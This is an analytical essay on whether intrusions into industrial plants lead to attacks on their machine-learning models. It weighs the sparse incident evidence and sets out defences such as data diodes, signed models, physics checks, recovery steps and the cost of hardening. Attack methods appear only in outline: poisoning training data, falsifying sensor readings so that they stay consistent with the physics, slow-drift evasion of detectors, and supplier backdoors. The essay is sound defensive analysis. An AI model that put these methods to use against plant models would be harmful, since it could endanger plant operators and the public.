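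In 2023, Raff and colleagues searched the ATLAS cases and some well-known papers for attacks that happened outside research and were meant to cause harm. They concluded that supposedly real-world cases often fail to meet these criteria. Of the eight examples they analysed, several were research demonstrations or flaws that the finder reported to the owner. One appears to have been a crime, a theft of government taxes, but they class it as black-box evasion, which requires little knowledge of the model.

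Larger collections are not much more helpful. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, including a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error. The database has an optional field for the attacker's intent, but contributors fill it in inconsistently, so nobody can reliably pick out the deliberate attacks.

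*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a collection of 7,714 "incidents". Of the 6,639 with a usable label, about 95% come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list weaknesses that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has used them.

Practitioners' own accounts are better evidence of frequency, though there are few of them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got round their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, and the researchers sorted their descriptions as follows:

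| What the practitioner described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as cryptocurrency mining | 4 |
| Unclear or no details | 9 |

Two of the three replies about evasion concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and those respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. In the clearer poisoning case, a partner company's staff had sabotaged the labels because they felt threatened by automation. They already had access to the data, so they didn't need to break in. In one of the data breaches, someone acquired training data, which could have been a first step towards attacking a model, but the respondent mentioned no later attack.

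If none of 139 randomly chosen practitioners had seen an intrusion lead to a model attack, the share of all practitioners who had would probably be below about 2% (the usual 95% limit is 3/139). The real limit is looser, because the sample wasn't random and nine of the replies were too vague to classify. The survey is also several years old and covers many industries.

More recent expert opinion agrees. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) finds relatively few documented incidents and says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen logins and supply-chain compromises to attacks optimised against a model. However, it is not independent confirmation, because it cites Apruzzese's paper and earlier work by Grosse, one of its own two lead authors.

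### What intruders did in 2025 and 2026

The aims of known intruders also count against premise 4. Dragos's summary of 2025 describes groups that mapped control loops, stole alarm data and extorted money, but it doesn't mention an attack on a machine-learning model. Some groups turned to wipers, which are malware that erases data. Pyroxene used one against Israeli targets in June 2025, and Bauxite moved from defacement to wipers of its own.

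Intruders have also reached machines that ran AI software. In the two ShadowRay campaigns and Microsoft's three cases, they took computing power and passwords, and investigators reported no change to a model. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a presentation on real attacks, likewise describes attacks on the systems that host AI as "not part of the actual model".

If half of such intrusions led to an attack on a model, the chance of seeing none in five independent cases would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If one in ten did, the chance would be 59%. The five cases are therefore evidence that model attacks don't usually follow, but they are too few to establish that such attacks are rare. As far as is known, none of the cases took place in a plant. The investigators also may not have examined every model closely.

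### Attacks that nobody sees

Attacks on plant models may be happening without anyone noticing. Dragos found adequate OT network monitoring in only 46% of its assessments, and it estimates that fewer than 10% of all OT networks have it. In 30% of the cases Dragos responded to, the first sign was an operational problem that the owner couldn't explain. It also found that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a security investigation.

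Even a plant that investigates an intrusion may not recognise an attack on a model. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) notes that organisations had no guidance on describing AI security incidents. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which practitioners often failed to distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security problems. A company might therefore report a data breach but not the poisoned model.

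Evidence of slow poisoning may also be gone before anyone notices the attack. EU law requires logs from certain AI systems to be kept for six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a gradual compromise may go unrecognised for longer than that. They are writing about AI agents, but a detector that retrains every month could have the same problem.

A rough calculation shows how much the lack of public cases can prove. Suppose that N intrusions lead to attacks on plant models and that each attack has a chance d of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them is (1 − d)ᴺ. Suppose also that a case becomes public only if the plant has adequate monitoring (46%), has criteria for investigating (18%) and publishes what it finds. If one plant in ten publishes, which is a guess, then

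d = 0.46 × 0.18 × 0.1 ≈ 0.8%.

With 100 such attacks, the chance of no public case would be a little over 40%, and with 360 it would be about 5%. The absence of public cases therefore makes many hundreds of attacks unlikely but is compatible with dozens. The true value of d may be higher, since plants without formal criteria sometimes investigate anyway, and a damaged machine is hard to overlook.

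The monitoring gap is a reason not to claim that these attacks never happen, but it isn't evidence that they do. The 30% figure describes how cases began, not what caused them, and a worn valve can also produce a problem that nobody can explain at first. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, one respondent described "something kind of like a poisoning attack" in which a single family of malware had distorted a model's training data, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

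Poor monitoring also weakens premise 3. An intruder has no reason to fool a detector if the plant doesn't have one or nobody reads its alarms. Attacks on detectors are therefore most likely at well-monitored plants, which are also the most likely to notice that something is wrong.

### Possible, intended or usual

An intrusion that reaches a plant's model or training data makes possible model-specific attacks that few outsiders could carry out. This is the best-supported meaning of "prelude", but it applies only to intrusions with that access, and the access doesn't show what the intruder will do next.

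There is no public evidence that anyone has broken into a plant to attack its models. Azurite and Voltzite stole alarm data and configuration files, which looks like preparation, but such data is more directly useful for attacking the machinery. Cary and Cebul describe researchers who used historian data alone to build a machine-learning model of a water-treatment test plant. An algorithm then tried different settings on this model and found 27 attacks that made a tank overflow. Attacks found this way also worked on the test plant itself, although it lacked the mechanical protection that a real plant might have. The method doesn't require the plant to use machine learning. An intruder who copies historian data may therefore be preparing to attack the machinery, the models or neither.

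Most intrusions almost certainly do not lead to attacks on models. Most victims probably have no model in production, most intruders want money, and those who want to cause damage have simpler methods. The evidence doesn't rule out a small number of attacks by states on well-defended plants.

No public industrial case appears to show an attacker breaking in, gaining access to a model or knowledge of it, and then making it fail by exploiting what the model has learned. Stuxnet's makers knew the centrifuges in detail but had no learned model to fool. Erba and colleagues fooled a detector on a working test plant, but without an intrusion.

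## What protects the models, and whether ordinary security is enough

An owner who finds an intruder on the cold-storage warehouse's network usually can't tell whether that person wants money, sabotage or a copy of the fault model. Many defences work in all three cases. A thief, a ransomware gang and someone who plans to poison the training data all have to reach the server and log in, so blocking either step stops them all.

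| Defence | Step it blocks | What can still get through | Main cost to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, with data flowing outwards only | Moving from the office or a supplier to the controllers | False readings that start inside the plant | Remote work is harder, and a model can't send settings back |
| Strong authentication | Logging in with a stolen password | Insiders, programs' own accounts | Slower access in an emergency |
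| Signed model files, hashed training data | Swapping a model or editing old records | Data that was false before anyone signed it | Each honest correction needs a new signature |
| Limits on what a model may write | Using the model's permissions to run the machinery | Harm within the limits | The model saves less money |
| Independent physics checks | Passing off impossible readings as real | False readings that obey the physics | Extra sensors, false alarms |
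| Logs of inputs and outputs | Hiding what happened | The attack itself | Staff time |
| Fallback to non-AI control | Turning a bad model into a stoppage | Harm done before the switch | Regular practice |

### Separate networks and logins

In April 2026, CISA published the guide *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, users and machines get no access rights just for being on the network, and designers assume that an intruder is already inside.

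The guide repeats the advice to send data outwards and recommends as few inbound connections as possible. A data diode enforces outward flow in hardware by letting data pass in only one direction. If the warehouse put one between the historian and the model's server, someone who took over that server would have no network path back to the plant. CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI also suggests a staging area, where the plant leaves the data a model needs and keeps a record of each transfer.

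A diode suits the fault model and the anomaly detector, which only inform staff. But if a demand model sends targets straight to the compressor controllers, the owner would have to open a second, narrow connection for those targets or have an operator type them in.

SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* says that attackers moved quickly from getting in to causing harm in poorly separated networks, while similar intrusions in well-separated networks were slower and easier to notice. It attributes the difference to network structure, not to tools or staffing. This observation comes from case work, and companies that separate their networks well probably do other things well too.

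CISA's zero-trust guide recommends routing logins through a jump host that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It also advises against connecting the office's identity system to the plant's. An administrator password stolen in the warehouse's office would then not work at level 3 or below.

A training program can't enter a code from a phone, so its account needs other limits. The warehouse could let the account read the historian but not write to it, and allow it to log in from only one machine. The guide also recommends password vaults, which store the passwords of powerful accounts and change them regularly.

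Strict access rules can be dangerous in an emergency. If refrigerant is leaking, an operator can't wait for a colleague to approve a login. The guide therefore calls for emergency accounts that work for a short time and leave a detailed record. It also advises making sure each part of the network can run on its own. If the warehouse's operator screens relied on an identity server in the office, cutting the link between the two to stop an attack could lock the operators out.

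An ordinary network scan for weaknesses can knock an old controller offline, and many updates have to wait for a planned shutdown. Until a vulnerable machine can be updated, the guide suggests isolating it and watching it more closely.

### Signed models and hashed data

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single reading in the file changes the hash, so an engineer who stored the file's hash in a safe place last year can tell whether anyone has edited the data since. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

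If the warehouse's prediction service loads only signed models, an intruder who overwrites the model file causes an error message instead of a false forecast. This works as long as the private key is kept elsewhere, such as on a machine that staff connect only to release a new model. An intruder with administrator rights could still switch off the signature check.

Hashing the warehouse's 50 gigabytes of training data at 500 megabytes a second would take less than two minutes. Handling legitimate changes takes more work, because engineers correct labels and rename sensors, and someone has to approve each new version.

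Raff and colleagues propose signing each training example together with its label. Changing a label from "failing" to "healthy" would then invalidate the signature. They acknowledge that an attacker could still alter the data before anyone labels it, or get a job as a labeller. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises protecting data against tampering from the moment it is collected.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft for NIST, also recommends that organisations verify the origin and integrity of training and input data as rigorously as they verify software and hardware, according to the National Law Review. Few plants are likely to do this yet, since sensor readings rarely come with information that could be used to check their origin or integrity.

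CISA's zero-trust guide prioritizes signing over encryption on the links between plant devices. Encryption can delay urgent messages, and an expired certificate can stop them. A signed message in plain text remains readable when the certificate expires.

### Limits, logs and fallback

Every reading and setting in a controller has a tag, and the zero-trust guide suggests assigning read and write permissions to individual tags. The warehouse could let the demand model write two cooling targets and nothing else.

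The owner can also limit how far the model moves a target. Suppose it may differ by at most 100 kW from what the controllers' own program would choose. An intruder who took over the model could then leave the store at most 100 kW short of cooling, which warms it by

100 / 1,500 ≈ 0.07 °C per hour.

The store would take at least 30 hours to warm from −20 °C to −18 °C. But if the model would otherwise have shifted 300 kW of cooling to nights when electricity is cheap, it can now shift only 100 kW.

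CISA's December guidance recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs and giving the model its own identity in the logs, separate from those of staff and machines. If the supervisory system records a command from the demand model at 2.07 but the prediction service made no such forecast, someone else is using the model's account. An intruder on the model's server could hide this by adding a false forecast to the log, so the plant should send the log to storage the server can't change. At 2 kilobytes per forecast, a year of records takes up only about 70 megabytes, so storing them is easier than reviewing them.

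The same guidance tells owners to set thresholds at which the plant stops using the model and returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Thresholds that reduce false alarms also delay the response to a bad model. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of the demand model's 96 forecasts a day, the warehouse will fall back unnecessarily about once a day. Requiring three rejections in a row makes false fallbacks much rarer, but a bad model then stays in use for an extra half-hour.

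Fallback also requires staff who can run the plant without the model. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. To keep staff in practice, the warehouse could switch off the demand model for one day a month, though this would slightly raise its electricity bill.

### Checking a learned model against physics

Water that flows into a tank must raise the level or flow out, whatever a model has learned. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to detect poisoning.

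BALLAST is mainly a defence against scouting. It keeps changing the network addresses of a plant's devices, which makes an intruder's map of the network out of date. These changes can delay the controllers' messages and disturb the process, so a learned model of the plant, called a digital twin, predicts the effect of each change, and BALLAST blocks any that looks unsafe. The twin retrains on historian records, and an attacker who alters those records could make it predict that dangerous changes are safe.

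The physics check compares the reported change in a tank's volume V with the flows in and out:

r = |dV/dt − inflow + outflow|.

With the inlet valve open and the pump running, inflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour and outflow is 1.8, so the volume should rise by 0.7 cubic metres an hour. If a falsified sensor reports a constant level, r is 0.7, twice the alarm threshold of 0.35. A poisoned twin may have learned to expect the constant level, but the equation has no learned parameters for poisoning to change.

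BALLAST flags possible tampering when the twin and the sensors agree but the water doesn't balance, which probably means the twin has learned from false readings. It also flags a sudden disagreement between the twin and the sensors when the water does balance, because the twin itself is then probably wrong.

In the poisoning test, the attacker could alter 10% of the records used for retraining. An attack succeeded if the poisoned twin approved a change that took the process outside its safe limits. Together, the two rules cut the success rate from 78.5% to 12.1%. The paper reports 100 trials for each type of attack, which should give whole percentages, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated these figures. Still, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

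The test ran entirely in software, with a simulated network and a simulated process based on the SWaT water-treatment plant in Singapore. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues haven't tried BALLAST on industrial network switches or physical controllers, and expect preliminary hardware results in early 2027. They also assume the attacker can't change the twin's file or the software that manages the network. An intruder with administrator rights on the warehouse's server could change any model file there.

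An attacker who knows the equation can alter the sensor readings and command records together so that the water still appears to balance. The researchers say their check doesn't cover this. Small falsifications may also get through. A reading falsified by 0.3 cubic metres an hour stays below the threshold, but after ten hours it hides 3 cubic metres of water.

Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more worn equipment. If a pump moves 20% less water than its rated 1.8 cubic metres an hour, r reaches 0.36 and the check raises an alarm even with no attacker present. The researchers haven't tested how the check behaves when real equipment wears out.

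The defence took 21.9 milliseconds on average to decide on and install an address change, within the researchers' 50-millisecond limit, although industrial switches could be much slower. Processor use rose from an eighth of a core without the defence to about half a core with it.

Such an equation would be harder to write for the warehouse, because its operators can measure the cooling the compressors deliver but not the heat that enters whenever someone opens a door. A second thermometer on separate wiring would be an easier check. CISA recommends training staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses. An operator who hears a compressor grinding can tell that something is wrong without the fault model.

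### Recovering a model after an intrusion

Suppose staff find an intruder on the warehouse's server on 1 December. They remove the intruder, rebuild the server and restore the fault model from the previous night's backup. The hash matches and the predictions resume.

The restored model may still be compromised, because the matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the backup. If the plant retrained the model on 1 November, after the intruder had altered the historian, the backup model was trained on altered data. The intruder may also have changed the alarm threshold or the input scaling. Any altered records still in the historian will damage the next version of the model.

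Recovery therefore starts with a date:

1. **Decide when the data stopped being trustworthy.** Staff look for the intruder's earliest trace, which may be weeks before the discovery. In this example, someone used the training program's account from an unfamiliar machine on 12 October. If the logs begin only on 1 October, the intruder may have arrived even earlier. Stored hashes of older data can help to settle this.
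2. **Restore a known good model.** The 1 October version predates the first trace. Staff restore it with the settings, alarm threshold and data-preparation program from the same day, and check all of them against stored hashes.
3. **Test it on held-back data.** This data must also predate 12 October, and the model must not have trained on it. Staff run the test on a separate machine with no connection to the equipment.
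4. **Run it beside the old controls.** The model receives live readings and makes predictions, but the ordinary thermostats and maintenance schedule run the plant. Staff compare its predictions with what happens.
5. **Reconnect it in stages.** The model first informs, then recommends, and regains permission to write only if it had that permission before. Staff leave the readings from 12 October to 1 December out of future training unless they can verify them.

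For the demand model, the last step means losing 50 days from two years of training data, or about 7%. If the intruder had been there for a year, the plant might have to start again.

Testing restores trust in some models faster than in others. Suppose the fault model's held-back data contains three breakdowns and the model predicts all three. A model that predicts only half of all breakdowns would still predict all three 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125).

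Running the model beside the old controls has the same weakness. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues propose that plants adopting BALLAST begin with 14 days of observation, which must include seven consecutive days with low error, followed by 14 days of restricted operation. In 14 days, the warehouse's demand model makes 1,344 forecasts that staff can compare with real demand. The compressors probably won't break down in that time, so staff should keep inspecting them on the ordinary schedule for much longer.

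If the demand model saves $300 a day, four weeks without it cost $8,400. An owner who has just lost several days of business may be tempted to skip the wait. Letting the model make recommendations after the first two weeks, with an operator checking every change, would recover some of the savings.

Plants have to do much of the protective work before an attack. CISA's zero-trust guide recommends a full backup before and after every configuration change, regular tests that the backups can be restored, and licensed copies of the engineering software on site. Plants also need to decide in advance which connections staff may cut, because isolating a system can itself stop the process. According to the SANS Institute, many organisations lacked the records they would need to investigate an incident. Without those records, a plant can't tell when the tampering happened or which backup is clean.

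### The case for leaving the model as it is

None of these defences makes the model itself harder to fool. Raff and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that most companies don't need to harden their models. Their case depends on what hardening costs, how often attacks on models happen and how well cheaper measures work.

They estimate that training a hardened model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. That is a serious obstacle for a large image model, but not for a small plant model. If the warehouse's fault model trains in two minutes, 1,000 times as much computing takes about 33 hours on the same machine. For such a model, the larger drawbacks are the specialist's time and the lost accuracy, which causes extra errors every day whether or not anyone attacks.

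The public record is thin, but it fits the premise that attacks on models are rare because intruders usually have easier ways to do harm.

The cheaper measures include signed labels, limits on who can query the model, and frequent retraining, which can make an attack designed for the old version fail. Another recommended measure is to check a random sample of the model's results by hand. If staff check 300 results and find none that an attacker caused, they can be fairly confident that such results make up less than 1% of the total. This helps against an attacker who needs thousands of successes, such as a spammer, but is less useful against a saboteur, who may need only one.

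In this argument, "ordinary security" therefore includes checking labels and the model's results, as well as installing updates and using good passwords. A company that only protects its servers hasn't met the conditions under which Raff and colleagues consider hardening unnecessary.

### People and sensors inside the fence

The strongest argument that ordinary security is not enough is that some attackers, such as insiders who already have a login, don't need to breach the network. In 2000, a disgruntled former employee used a laptop, a radio transmitter and knowledge of the system to release a million litres of raw sewage in Maroochy Shire, Australia. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, argue that the industry learned too little from this case because it treated the attack as one man's revenge. The attack didn't involve machine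 learning, but someone with similar knowledge could send false readings to a model.

A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor, either because the supplier put it there or because an intruder tampered with the model before the supplier signed it. The SANS Institute reports that attackers increasingly target engineering firms and other suppliers, many of which have trusted access to several plants.

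Sensors in the field may be the easiest target. Someone can lower a cold-room thermometer's reading by holding an ice pack against it, without touching a computer. Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out that a compromised sensor can correctly sign false data. They suggest sensors that derive their keys from tiny physical variations in their own chips, which makes the keys very hard to copy. Such a key proves which thermometer sent the reading, but it would not stop someone from changing that reading with an ice pack.

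Raff and colleagues accept part of this reply. Besides their exception for data thefts, they recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others consider hardened models. They also expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security, so they advise every company to include hardening in its long-term plans.

The reply shows that keeping intruders off the network isn't enough, but not that hardening the model is the right remedy. The ice pack would fool a simple thermostat as well as a model, and a second thermometer would expose it. Training a model to resist small changes in its inputs may not remove a supplier's backdoor. Hardening is most useful against an attacker who controls several sensors and calculates false readings that look plausible together.

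Malikussaid and Sutiyo tested that kind of hardening on a simulated chemical plant. An attacking program learned by trial and error to disrupt the process without triggering the detectors, and the researchers then retrained the detectors on its attacks. In one attack, the program raised coolant flow over 90 minutes, slowly enough to look like normal drift, and then sharply changed two valve settings. Before hardening, the detectors often missed such attacks or took more than 20 minutes to detect them; afterwards, they took three and a half minutes. Their F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.65 to 0.89.

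The detectors had trained on attacks from the same program that tested them, so some improvement was inevitable. The researchers acknowledge this and say they want a process that keeps finding new weaknesses. A plant facing a different attacker would probably gain less. In Pasikhani's tests, for example, adversarial training did little against an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors.

### What hardening would have to save

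A rough calculation shows when hardening is worth its cost. Suppose the warehouse's fault model makes 35,040 predictions a year with 95% accuracy, and hardening lowers its accuracy to 94%. It would then make about 350 more errors a year. If each error takes $20 of an engineer's time, the extra errors cost about $7,000 a year. Specialist help costs another $10,000, so hardening costs about $17,000 a year in total.

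Under the assumptions of Raff and colleagues' break-even formula, the hardened model gets 94% of hostile inputs right and the ordinary one none. The result then depends mostly on how often hostile inputs arrive:

| Hostile inputs | Prevented per year | Hardening pays if one hostile error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 predictions | 3.3 | About $5,200 |
| One every 50 years | 0.019 | About $900,000 |

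A missed compressor fault could easily cost $5,200, but most would cost less than $900,000 in a warehouse where staff can read the thermometers and call a repair firm. Ordinary security moves a plant towards the lower row by keeping out attackers who must come through the network. It does much less for an unguarded roadside pumping station, where anyone with a bolt cutter can reach the sensors. An undetected overflow or chemical release there could cost far more than $900,000, so a hardened detector might be worth buying, though a second sensor and a better lock would probably be cheaper.
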